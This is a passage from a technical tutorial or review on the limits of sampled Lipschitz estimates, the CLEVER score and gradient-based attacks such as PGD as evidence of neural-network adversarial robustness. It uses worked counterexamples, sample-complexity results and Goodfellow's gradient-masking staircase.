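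This error cannot occur with the centre-gain function. If a sample x has a margin of zero or less, its ratio with the centre is at least m(x₀) / ‖x − x₀‖, so the calculated radius is at most the distance to x. However, the ball can still contain an adversarial point that was not sampled.

TorchLean generates its own samples for the centre gain. For each sample, it derives a direction from a number, scales it to a length between 0 and ε, and adds it to the centre. It then checks whether each candidate lies in the ball and discards those that fail. The only documented guarantee is that the surviving samples lie in the ball. The procedure does not model a probability distribution. It is deterministic, so running it again with the same settings produces the same samples and cannot find a dip that they missed the first time.

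The accompanying guide describes a sampled maximum as evidence, a debugging aid or a tool for finding counterexamples. It contrasts this with a typical robustness notebook, which, as TorchLean describes it, computes the "max observed ratio" and reports it as a property of the model.

### How often random samples miss

The dip is 0.002 wide in an interval of length 2, so an independent uniform draw misses it with probability 0.999, and N draws all miss it with probability 0.999^N. This is about 37% for 1,000 draws and 5% for 3,000. When all 1,000 draws miss the dip, all 499,500 pairs have the same ratio of 0.2, which can look like stronger evidence than it is because the pairs come from only 1,000 evaluations of the margin.

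One sampled point in the dip is not enough to find the Lipschitz constant. The lowest point of the dip, paired with 0.2, gives a ratio of only 19.8. To get a ratio of 2000.2, both points in a pair must lie on the right side of the dip, between 0.3 and 0.301, and 1,000 draws include such a pair about 9% of the time.

Sampling gradients instead of ratios gets more information from a draw that lands in the dip. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard result that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a convex domain is the supremum of its gradient's length. The margin m has three corners inside the dip, but away from them its slope plays the same role. A single draw inside the dip therefore gives a gradient length of 1999.8 or 2000.2, but there is still a 37% chance that all 1,000 draws miss the dip.

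Evenly spaced points can still miss the dip. The 1,000 points −0.999, −0.997 and so on up to 0.999 include both edges of the dip but nothing between them. Every ratio on this grid is 0.2, even though every input in the interval is within 0.001 of a grid point.

In high dimensions, uniform sampling can miss a region even when it is not narrow like the dip. Halving a ball's radius in d dimensions multiplies its volume by 2⁻ᵈ. For MNIST's 784 pixels, a region with half the ball's radius therefore fills about 10⁻²³⁶ of the ball, and uniform draws will practically never land there. A search that follows gradients may find the region, but its success depends on whether the gradients lead there, not on the number of random samples.

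If none of the sampled inputs is bad, we can still say, with a stated level of confidence, that at most a certain share of all inputs is bad, but we cannot conclude that the share is zero.

### No finite set of queries is enough

Choosing inputs more cleverly does not remove the problem. Suppose an algorithm can get information about f only by evaluating it at chosen inputs, and can use each value to choose the next input. After N evaluations, it outputs a number as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

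Choose a point z that it did not query, and let q be the nearest queried point, at distance r. Define a second function by adding a spike to one output of f:

g(x) = f(x) + H·max(0, 1 − ‖x − z‖ / r)

The spike has height H at z and is zero at every distance of r or more, so f and g agree at all N queries. The algorithm therefore receives the same answers on g as on f, makes the same queries and reports the same number. But the ratio between z and q for g is at least (H − ‖f(z) − f(q)‖) / r, which exceeds the reported number if H is large enough.

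This argument also applies to random queries. If we divide the domain into 100N separate regions and the algorithm makes only N queries, at least one region has at most a 1% chance of being queried. The algorithm misses a tall spike in that region at least 99% of the time.

Knowing that f is a ReLU network doesn't help either if its weights are unknown or ignored. In the maximum norm the spike is piecewise linear, so a larger ReLU network can compute g exactly. Multiplying L̂ by a safety factor of 2 or 100 doesn't give a guarantee, because a taller spike can still exceed the result. A statistical extrapolation beyond the sampled maximum needs some assumption that excludes such functions. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) also notes that one pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. It therefore proposes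 measuring how hard a function is to learn by an average instead of the worst case. An average is sensible for learning, where rare fluctuations have little effect, but not for robustness, because an attacker can target those fluctuations.

### Knowledge that closes the gap

A bound on curvature turns a grid of samples into a proof. Suppose somebody has proved that the slope of a margin on [−1, 1] changes by at most K per unit of distance. Take a grid with spacing h. Between two neighbouring grid points, the slope somewhere equals their ratio, by the mean value theorem, and elsewhere between them it differs from that value by at most Kh. Therefore

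L ≤ largest ratio between neighbours + Kh.

With K = 10, a spacing of 0.01 and a largest ratio of 0.2, the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.3. If the margin at 0 is 1, the radius is about 3.3, so 201 evaluations are enough to certify the whole interval.

This proof excludes the dip because a slope of −1999.8 cannot turn into 2000.2 within a short distance when K is 10. The proof would not apply to m itself, or to any ReLU network whose slope changes at a corner, because the slope jumps there and no finite K exists. Rounding off all three corners of m, each over a width of 0.0001, would make K finite but at least 40 million, because the slope changes by 4,000 at the lowest corner. The grid would then need about 80 million points to bring Kh down to 1. In d dimensions, a grid with n points per axis has nᵈ points, so even two points along each of 784 axes make about 10²³⁶ points.

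A proved Lipschitz bound can also make samples useful beyond the centre. With L = 2000.2 known, every evaluation certifies a short interval around its own input, about 0.001 wide where the margin is near 1. Roughly 500 well-placed evaluations therefore cover the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, whereas the evaluation at 0 certifies only a radius of 0.0005. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz study the general version of this task, in which an algorithm must find an approximate maximum of a Lipschitz function and certify its accuracy. Under a weak condition on the domain, they show that the optimal number of evaluations is nearly proportional to

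∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + τ)ᵈ,

where τ is the required accuracy and d the dimension. Applied to the negative of a margin, the formula makes inputs with margins close to the minimum the most expensive, since each evaluation there rules out only a small neighbourhood.

If the domain is finite, checking every point in it requires no assumption about smoothness. *Data-intrinsic approximation in metric spaces* (Dölz and Multerer, 2025) notes that a sampled measure of variation equals the true one when the samples are the entire domain. This is practical for the one-dimensional example, because the float32 format has only about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1. A program can evaluate the classifier at each of them and compare the answer with the one at 0, which determines whether the classifier is robust as it runs, including the effects of rounding. With two inputs there are already about 4.5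 × 10¹⁸ cases, and the ball of 10⁵⁴⁸ MNIST images mentioned earlier is far too large to check.

### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

For smooth functions, the cost of estimating a Lipschitz constant has a known minimum. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, consider functions on a cube with side a in d dimensions, with all second derivatives at most K. Suppose an algorithm may choose its queries freely, receives exact values, and must estimate the constant to within τ for every such function. In the Euclidean norm, the number of queries must then be at least

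(aK / 20τ)ᵈ.

The product aK limits how much each component of the gradient can change along one side of the cube. In d dimensions, halving the tolerance multiplies the lower bound on the number of queries by 2ᵈ. For 784 dimensions and a tolerance of aK/40, the bound is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶ queries. If the tolerance is aK/20 or more, the bound is at most one query, which is too low to be useful, so a crude estimate might need only a few queries.

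Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this growth rate. It divides the domain into small cells, fits a plane to the samples in each cell by least squares, and reports the slope of the steepest plane. Its running time is proportional to the number of samples, while comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of that number. When K is known, the algorithm's error is guaranteed to be below τ, so adding τ to its estimate gives a valid upper bound. The spike argument does not apply here because a limit on second derivatives rules out tall, narrow spikes.

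*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) examines the worst case for the largest sampled ratio, a function that is steepest at a single point. To estimate that slope well, a tester needs two samples close to the point, on opposite sides of it and roughly aligned with the steepest direction. For n uniform samples in d dimensions and an error tolerance δ, the probability of failure is at most 3·exp(−nκδ²ᵈ⁻¹), where κ depends on the dimension. For δ = 0.1, each added dimension multiplies the number of samples that this bound requires by 100, before any change in κ. Fewer samples may be enough, but Huang and colleagues' result shows that the number needed for precise estimates must grow exponentially with dimension.

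*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) rounds the sampled ratio up to the next value in a preset list, so the estimate can exceed the true constant. The paper proves that, with random evaluations, the estimate becomes a valid Lipschitz bound after finitely many steps, but the number of steps depends on the unknown function. If the preset values are powers of 2, a tester who misses the dip rounds 0.2 up to 0.25, and the estimate remains invalid until the samples contain a ratio above 1,024.

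With noisy measurements, the largest sampled ratio can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. If measurements of a constant function contain errors of 0.01, two inputs 0.0001 apart can give a ratio of 100 or more, although the true constant is 0. Under normally distributed noise and random sampling, the number of queries that Huang and colleagues' bound requires grows roughly as τ to the power −(d + 4), instead of −d. This result holds only in the limit of small τ.

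Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, restores the lower bound when simulations are noisy. The method finds the smallest λ for which some function with Lipschitz constant at most λ fits the measured averages acceptably. For a chosen α, this λ does not exceed the true constant with probability at least 1 − α, and it approaches the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. The proof assumes normal noise with bounded variance, a closed and bounded domain, independently drawn inputs and more than three measurements at each input.

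Despite the title, Keslin states that no upper bound can be estimated unless every input has been sampled. He suggests that a large α makes the estimate more likely to exceed the true constant, so that it is an upper bound "in some sense". But the proved inequality limits only how often the estimate is too high. Setting α to 0.95 guarantees that the estimate exceeds the true constant at most 95% of the time, but it may do so much less often. If the samples miss the dip, functions with a slope of 0.2 fit them at any α.

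### Sampled moduli of continuity

A single constant does not show the scale at which a function varies. The modulus of continuity, ω(t), is the largest change in output between any two inputs at most t apart, and the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of ω(t)/t. For the margin m, the dip makes ω(0.001) about 2, while ω(2) is only 2.14. A sampled modulus is the largest change over only the sampled pairs at most t apart. Dölz and Multerer use the same argument as for L̂ to prove that it never exceeds the true modulus at any t and never falls when samples are added.

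They also limit the error. Suppose every input lies within r/2 of a sample, and r is at most t. In a convex domain, their result leads to a simpler inequality, which Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, state as

0 ≤ ω(t) − sampled ω(t) ≤ 3ω(r).

The right-hand side of the theorem's bound contains the true modulus ω(r), which the tester does not know. On the evenly spaced grid that misses the dip, r is 0.002 and the sampled modulus at r is 0.0004. Using the sampled modulus in the bound would suggest an error of at most 0.0012, but the actual error is 2. The true modulus at r is about 2.0004, so the theorem correctly allows an error of up to about 6. A user can apply the theorem only with an independent upper bound on ω(r).

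For the Lipschitz constant, the estimate by Dölz and colleagues is weaker still. It contains the term 4ω(r)/q, where q is the smallest distance between two samples. In a convex domain that the samples cover in this way, q cannot exceed r, so the term is at least 4ω(r)/r, which tends to 4L as the samples become denser. The error of a sampled ratio can never exceed L, so this bound gives no information. Dölz and colleagues do obtain shrinking rates for some weaker measures of smoothness, and Dölz and Multerer prove convergence without a rate under suitable continuity conditions.

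Covering the domain also takes a number of samples that grows at least exponentially with the dimension, as Dölz and Multerer show by comparing volumes. At least 2⁷⁸⁴ samples are needed to put every point of a 784-dimensional ball within half the ball's radius of a sample.

Dölz and colleagues obtained good estimates for simple models. For a one-layer linear model of California house prices, the sampled ratio was 1.11 and the exact constant was 1.12. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so samples can miss the steepest direction, but there is no hidden dip to miss. For AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, they compared only images within the same batch to save time. The estimate rose from 0.0077 with batches of 10 to 0.0106 with batches of 100, and stayed at 0.0106 with batches of 1,000. This plateau is weak evidence that the search has found the maximum, because the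 estimate in the dip example also stays constant, at exactly 0.2, until a sample lands in the dip.

Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, sampled gradients instead of pairs. One version draws inputs uniformly, while an adaptive version divides the domain into regions and samples more often where it has found steep or varied gradients. They tested both on networks trained to distinguish the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and compared the results with those from an exact solver and from LipSDP, which computes upper bounds. The table shows the best of five runs.

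| Hidden layers | Samples | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling | Exact constant | LipSDP's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 8 units | 5,000 | 77.08 | 77.08 | 77.09 | 100.77 |
| 2 layers of 8 units | 10,000 | 79.02 | 79.02 | 79.25 | 104.73 |
| 2 layers of 20 units | 150,000 | 277.22 | 290.13 | 349.67 | 479.54 |
| 5 layers of 8 units | 100,000 | 94.15 | 94.15 | unknown | 429.07 |

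On the two smallest networks, sampling was within 0.3% of the exact value. On the network with two layers of 20 units, uniform sampling fell 21% short and adaptive sampling 17%, despite many more samples. A radius based on the uniform estimate would be 26% too large.

Nazarov and colleagues describe LipSDP's bound for the last network as very loose, at least 356% too high. That percentage is relative to the sampled value of 94.15, which is only a lower bound on the true constant. Since the true constant may be higher, LipSDP's bound is at most 356% too high, rather than at least. The two sampling methods agree, but both could have missed the same steep region.

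People still use sampled estimates because they take little compute and are often closer to the true constant than the simplest upper bounds. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies language models stored with very few bits per weight, measures smoothness with a sampled lower bound. The paper describes this measure as practical but notes that it does not strictly meet the definition of a Lipschitz constant. Sampled ratios can help compare models on the same inputs, but a higher ratio for one model does not prove that its true constant is higher.

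### What a large ratio proves

A sampled ratio refutes any claimed Lipschitz bound below it. Suppose somebody claims that m changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. The margins at the inputs 0.3 and 0.301 are −0.94 and 1.0602, so the ratio is 2000.2 and the claim is false. Anyone can repeat this calculation without knowing how the tester found the pair or assuming anything about the rest of the function. The pair must lie in the region that the claim covers, and the tester must use the same function and norms as the claim.

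Dölz and colleagues found apparent refutations of this kind when they compared their sampled ratios with ECLipsE, a method for certified Lipschitz estimates. On four networks trained on the house-price data, ECLipsE's estimate was below the largest sampled ratio, so it cannot be an upper bound if the calculations are exact. But the two values nearly coincide on the three of these networks for which they plot both, so a careful tester would first rule out rounding error.

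Rounding matters most when the inputs are very close together. Near an output of 1, float32 rounding can shift each value by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the inputs are 10⁻⁶ apart, this can add 0.12 to the ratio, enough to make a true bound of 0.2 look false. Automatic differentiation, which machine-learning software uses to compute slopes, can also give wrong gradients at the corners of functions such as ReLU. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is zero everywhere, but with the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the software returns a slope of −1 there. Nazarov and colleagues note that such errors occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, so a random draw is unlikely to hit one. A tester can check a suspicious gradient against the outputs at two separate inputs.

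A robustness claim can be true even if the Lipschitz bound used to derive it is false. With the false bound of 5, the calculation at x₀ = 0 gives a radius of 0.2. The classifier does predict A everywhere within that radius, since its prediction first changes at about 0.2995. But the pair in the dip disproves the bound that the proof relied on, so the tester needs a different proof to certify the same radius.

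## Estimating the maximum statistically: the CLEVER score

The largest sampled slope may be lower than the true maximum, and a tester can try to estimate by how much. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that extrapolates from observed maxima to values that nobody has observed. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied it to gradients in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates a distance within which the classifier's answer stays the same. This estimate is not a proven bound, unlike the certified radii for ReLU networks in the first table above, which come from work that Weng and Zhang also led.

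The CLEVER score is meant to measure robustness without depending on any particular attack. If developers judge a network by the attacks they have tried, the result depends on the strength of those attacks as well as on the network, and a network trained to resist one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

### From gradients to a score

CLEVER uses the theorem from the earlier radius calculations, which says that dividing the margin g(x₀) over another class by the margin's Lipschitz constant L gives a safe radius. Here L only has to hold within a ball of radius R around the input x₀, so the safe radius cannot exceed R. We can compute g(x₀) by running the network on x₀, but we don't know L, which is the greatest length of the gradient of g in the ball.

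CLEVER estimates L in five steps:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball and calculate the length of the gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 lengths and discard the rest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin g(x₀) by this estimate. If the result is larger than R, report R instead.

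Weng and colleagues used these settings in their main experiments, with R = 5. The steps give a score for one target class. To get a score that covers every change of answer, the tester repeats the steps for each of the other target classes and takes the smallest result.

The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a batch maximum is at most y as

exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

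The fit chooses the endpoint a, the scale b and the shape c that make the observed maxima most likely. Suppose the margin is 6, the largest of the 500 maxima is 3.8 and the fitted endpoint is 4. The score is then 6/4 = 1.5, whereas the sampled maximum alone would give 1.58. The fitted endpoint can never lie below an observed maximum, because the distribution assigns zero probability to values above a. The CLEVER score is therefore never higher than the score computed from the raw maximum of the same samples.

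On one graphics card of the time, a batch took 2.9 seconds for the small image network MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. At that rate, 500 batches for one image and one target class take about 74 minutes on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score, and they suggest adding batches until the score stabilizes. As with the sampled ratios for AlexNet, a stable score may only mean that every batch has missed the same steep region.

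### The assumption behind the fit

The choice of distribution is based on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. By this theorem, if the maxima of larger and larger batches, suitably shifted and rescaled, approach a limiting distribution that is not concentrated on one value, that limit belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because gradient lengths in the ball cannot exceed L, and it is the only one of the three with a finite upper endpoint. However, a finite bound does not guarantee a reverse Weibull limit, since the maxima of some bounded quantities approach a Gumbel distribution.

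A more basic difficulty is that the limit may not exist. In their appendix, Weng and colleagues examine a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The units divide the input space into regions, each with a constant gradient. With three units and two inputs there are at most seven regions, so the gradient length takes at most seven values. The largest value in the ball occurs on a region with positive volume, so once the batches are large enough, almost every batch maximum equals that value, and no rescaling gives a distribution from any of the three families.

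Deeper ReLU networks consist of finitely many linear pieces, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. They may have so many pieces that the gradient lengths look continuous at practical batch sizes. A reverse Weibull curve may then describe the maxima well, but this has to be tested on each network.

Weng and colleagues tested the claim with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a fitted curve and the data. At the 5% level, the fit passed for at least 93% of the images on every network, and for all of them on several networks. This support is weaker than it appears, because a valid test at this level rejects a correct model about once in twenty times, so a long run without any rejection suggests that the test was too lenient. This is probably because they tested each curve on the same maxima to which they had fitted it. A good fit also describes only the maxima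 in the samples, so it cannot reveal a steep region that all the batches missed.

### Comparison with attacks and pairwise slopes

To check the scores, Weng and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, a strong search for small Euclidean changes, on the same images and target classes. A score above the attack distance is not a valid lower bound. The table shows averages for the runner-up class, which is usually the easiest target. Its last column uses Wood and Zhang's 1996 estimator, without the cap at R.

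| Network | Attack distance | CLEVER score | Wood and Zhang's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.128 | 1.383 | 7.853 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 | 7.921 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 | 23.548 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 | 2.195 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 | not run |
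| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 | not run |

Wood and Zhang also fitted an extreme value distribution, but to the slopes between pairs of sampled points, and they designed their method for functions of one variable. In many dimensions, the line between two random points is rarely close to the steepest direction. For a linear function of 784 pixels, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/28 of the gradient's length. The method therefore underestimates L, and the resulting distances are far too large. CLEVER avoids this source of error by measuring the gradient itself.

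CLEVER's averages are much closer to the attack distances and, for most networks, lie below them, as a lower bound should. Weng and colleagues emphasise this agreement. But for the runner-up class, the average score exceeds the average attack distance on three of the eleven networks, and on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network it is more than twice as large. On each of these three networks, the score must be too high for at least one image. The goodness-of-fit test did not detect the problem on the two fully connected networks, where it accepted the fit for every image.

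The same kind of error appears in individual images. On Inception-v3, the Euclidean score exceeded the attack distance for 25% of images when the target was the least likely class, 23% for a random class and 15% for the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small. The actual error rates could be higher than these percentages, because a score below the attack distance can still exceed the true distance.

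The geometry of the ball may explain some of the errors. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with R = 5 the chance that a uniform draw lands within 4.9 of the centre is about 10⁻²⁷. All 512,000 gradients therefore come from images with strong random noise, at a distance of almost 5 from the original. The attack on the fully connected network needed a distance of only 0.262 on average. If the network is steeper near the original image than among noisy ones, the samples will miss that steeper region. A smaller R brings the samples closer but also lowers the largest score the method can report.

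### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow constructed a case in which the score fails completely. He begins with a function g that is highly sensitive to its input, such as an ordinary network with no defence against adversarial examples. In front of it he places a staircase function,

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255,

which rounds each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The new classifier computes g(h(x)).

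The staircase hardly affects what the classifier does, because ordinary digital images already store pixel values as multiples of 1/255, which h leaves unchanged. Any such image that fools g also fools the new classifier, so the new classifier is no more robust to altered images of this kind.

But the staircase is flat everywhere except at the jumps, and a random real number has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and the combined function looks constant. In CLEVER's last step, the tester would divide a positive margin by zero, and the cap would turn the result into R, the highest possible score.

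CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz functions, and a function with jumps is not Lipschitz. Goodfellow answers this objection by replacing each jump with a steep linear ramp. If the ramp occupies a fraction δ of each step, a random value lands on a flat part with probability 1 − δ, and the slope on the ramps is 1/δ. As δ shrinks, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit, while the chance of sampling a ramp falls towards zero.

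For sampling to miss the ramps on images, δ has to be very small. Goodfellow's illustration uses δ = 1/5, but with 784 pixels, practically every sampled image would have some pixels on ramps. CLEVER's 512,000 samples contain about 400 million pixel values. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, there is a 96% chance that none of them lands on a ramp, although the slope there is ten billion. The samples then miss the steep region, as they missed the narrow dip in the earlier example, and fitting a distribution to the maxima does not help because they are all zero.

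Goodfellow also argues that the theory's conditions never hold on a real computer. Rounding turns every rise into a series of small jumps, so any non-constant function fails to be Lipschitz. In his more practical example, a sigmoid unit, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, becomes so flat for large inputs that the computer may round its slope to zero. The network then looks insensitive even if a larger change to the input would move the unit back into its steep range.

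Such failures produce no warning. Someone who knows about the staircase can remove it before calculating the score, but anyone else sees only a high score and cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have disappeared. Goodfellow, who summarises his objection as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", calls this problem gradient masking. It also makes attacks fail.

### The reply

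Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied later the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They intend CLEVER for network designers, who know how the network processes its input, and they offer three remedies for masked gradients.

They first point out that CLEVER uses logits, the raw class scores, instead of the probabilities computed from them. This avoids the flat regions of the final step, where a probability close to 1 barely responds to changes in the scores. It doesn't solve the problem for sigmoid units inside the network, which were Goodfellow's example. At an input of 20, a sigmoid's true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but in float32 its output rounds to 1, so the usual formula for the slope, output × (1 − output), gives exactly 0.

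The second remedy is to take many random samples, so that some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients. This is reasonable against a defence that flattens the function only near the original image. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so there is no unmasked region to sample.

Their third remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique from research on attacks. It applies the staircase when calculating the network's output but ignores it when calculating the gradient. Because h(x) is close to x, BPDA uses the gradient of g at the rounded input in place of the gradient of the combined function. Weng and colleagues tried this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two transformations that mask gradients.

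| Input transformation | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Colour values reduced from 8 bits to 3 | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores fell somewhat, so with BPDA the masked networks did not get the inflated scores that Goodfellow described. Weng and colleagues conclude that their results "remedy the concerns" he raised.

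They do so for a staircase that the user knows about, a case in which Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates. His version with ramps is harder to spot, because two ReLU units can produce each ramp, and a designer might not recognise the result as a separate rounding step. The software can also calculate its gradient without raising an error, so the user gets no warning that BPDA is needed.

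BPDA also changes what the score estimates. The original theorem needs the Lipschitz constant of the function that the classifier computes, but the substituted gradients describe g without the rounding. In the 3-bit transformation, a colour value of 31 becomes 0 while 32 stays at 32, so a change of one step in the original value can change the input to g by 32 steps. Dividing the margin by even the exact Lipschitz constant of g would therefore not give a safe radius for the combined classifier.

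The method's code page, *CLEVER* by huanzhang12, rejects Goodfellow's claim that rounding makes every function on a computer behave like a staircase, because the software calculates gradients by automatic differentiation. This procedure applies the rules of calculus to the network's formula instead of comparing outputs at nearby inputs, so it usually returns useful gradients even though the outputs are rounded. But those gradients describe the exact formula, while the program that runs also has rounding errors.

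The reply also introduces a second-order score for networks with smooth units. It uses the margin γ and the gradient length b at the centre, together with the largest curvature a in the ball. At distance t from the centre, the margin is at least

γ − bt − at²/2,

which stays positive until t = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a. For γ = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, this distance is about 0.62. The inequality is proved, but Weng and colleagues estimate a by sampling and fitting, as they did with L. Unlike the proved limit in the earlier grid example, this estimate can be too low, because the samples can miss the most curved region.

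On a CIFAR-10 network, the average first-order and second-order scores for the least likely class were 0.057 and 0.051, compared with an attack distance of 0.310. The agreement between the two scores is limited evidence that either is a valid bound, because both depend on random samples from the same kind of ball.

None of the remedies bounds the error of the fitted endpoint. CLEVER reports a single number, with no confidence level for the claim that the true distance is at least that large. The high scores on Inception-v3 occurred without a staircase or any deliberate masking.

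### How surveys and software describe the score

Some early descriptions presented the estimate as a guarantee. An abstract that O'Reilly published for a 2018 conference talk says that CLEVER estimates "a certified attack lower bound" below which no attack can succeed. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which describes a widely used software library that includes the score, says that CLEVER "estimates" a lower bound, but then explains the bound as a distance within which the class cannot change. That is true of the bound in the theorem, but not necessarily of the number that the software returns.

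The code page describes the score more carefully, as an "estimated robustness lower bound" that "roughly reflects" the smallest adversarial change, and includes a warning that results vary slightly between runs.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists CLEVER among methods with "statistical guarantees", which it defines as providing a quantitative error tolerance. CLEVER provides no error tolerance, so the label is inaccurate. The same entry also cites Goodfellow and says, accurately, that the method has a soundness problem.

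The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues says that CLEVER scales to large networks and often gives tight estimates, but it states twice that the score provides no formal certificate. One of those statements appears in a section on certifiable robustness that also covers methods that do prove their bounds, so a reader who looks only at the headings could mistake CLEVER for one of them.

As of 2026, the software library Adversarial Robustness Toolbox still includes CLEVER in *art.metrics*, its module for "metrics and verifications". The documentation entry explains the settings for the number of batches, the batch size and the radius, but describes the output only as "CLEVER score". It neither claims that the score is a guarantee nor warns that it is not one. It links to the original paper, whose conclusion lists "strong theoretical guarantees" among the score's advantages.

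## Why a failed attack does not show that no adversarial point exists

Goodfellow's staircase defeats both CLEVER and gradient-based attacks, yet many published robustness figures come from such attacks. A tester attacks each test image and counts the network as robust on each image where the attack fails, but no widely used attack is guaranteed to find an adversarial point whenever one exists.

### How projected gradient descent searches

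Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the point in the ε-ball where a chosen loss is highest. A loss is a number that grows as the network does worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the maximum norm, the search runs as follows:

1. Start at the original image x₀ or at a random point of the ball.
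2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss according to the gradient.
4. Project the result back into the ball, by resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε to the nearest permitted value. Do the same for pixels outside the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and check whether the classifier's answer has changed.
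6. If it has not, start again from another random point.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older attack that takes a single step of size ε. Casadio and colleagues describe PGD as repeated FGSM, but their formula leaves out the projection back onto the ball. Without it, ten full steps could move a pixel by 10ε, and a wrong answer outside the ball would not refute robustness inside it.

Following the gradient is far more effective than adding random noise when an attack depends on many small changes adding up. Suppose a margin depends linearly on 784 pixels, and changing any one pixel by ε in the right direction lowers it by ε. Changing all of them lowers it by 784ε. With uniform random noise of the same maximum size, the changes mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the resulting shift in the margin is only about 16ε. If the margin is 200ε, one FGSM step finds an adversarial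 point, while random noise would have to lower the margin by more than twelve standard deviations.

### Where the search stops short

Networks are not linear, so the gradient at one point may lead away from the adversarial points. For example, the earlier margin with a narrow dip rises gently from left to right, except near 0.3, where it drops below zero. Suppose PGD starts at 0 and takes steps of 0.05 to lower the margin, staying within the ball of radius 0.5 around 0. The margin decreases to the left of 0, so PGD moves left to −0.5 in ten steps, where the margin is 0.9. Every further step leads out of the ball, and the projection brings it back to −0.5. The loss has a local maximum there, so running PGD for longer will not find the adversarial points near 0.3.

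Restarts help a little. A run that starts to the right of the dip moves left across it, but its steps are about 50 times as long as the misclassified stretch, so it usually jumps over. A run from a uniformly random start succeeds about 0.42% of the time, so a hundred runs of 20 steps find an adversarial point with a probability of about 35%. Two thousand random draws, which take a similar amount of computation, would find one 85% of the time, because the gradient doesn't help in this example. Shortening the steps to 0.0005 and allowing 400 of them raises the success rate of a single run to about 20%. The success rate changes with the attack's settings even though the classifier stays the same.

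The verifier α,β-CROWN uses PGD to look for counterexamples, and its success depends partly on luck. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran it with five random seeds on balls known to contain adversarial points. On one network, it found between 55.6% and 66.7% of them, depending on the seed. The attacker's effort also matters. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of attacks on language models, attackers succeeded in 0–1% of cases with one round, and in 8.3–19% with fifteen rounds and the chance to adapt to earlier responses.

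The choice of loss can also stop the search. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it turns a margin of 1.5 into 1,500. The computed probability of the winning class then rounds to 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to 0. PGD stays at its starting point, so a run with many restarts amounts to random sampling. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, avoid this with a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores does not change it. AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks, uses this loss and includes one attack that needs no gradients.

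Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can miss an adversarial point. Suppose that at one point in the ball, the correct class has probability 0.45 and the other two classes have 0.30 and 0.25. At a second point, the correct class has 0.48 and one of the others has 0.50. The loss is 0.80 at the first point and 0.73 at the second, so the search returns the first, although only the second is misclassified. Minimizing the correct class's margin over each other class in turn avoids this error.

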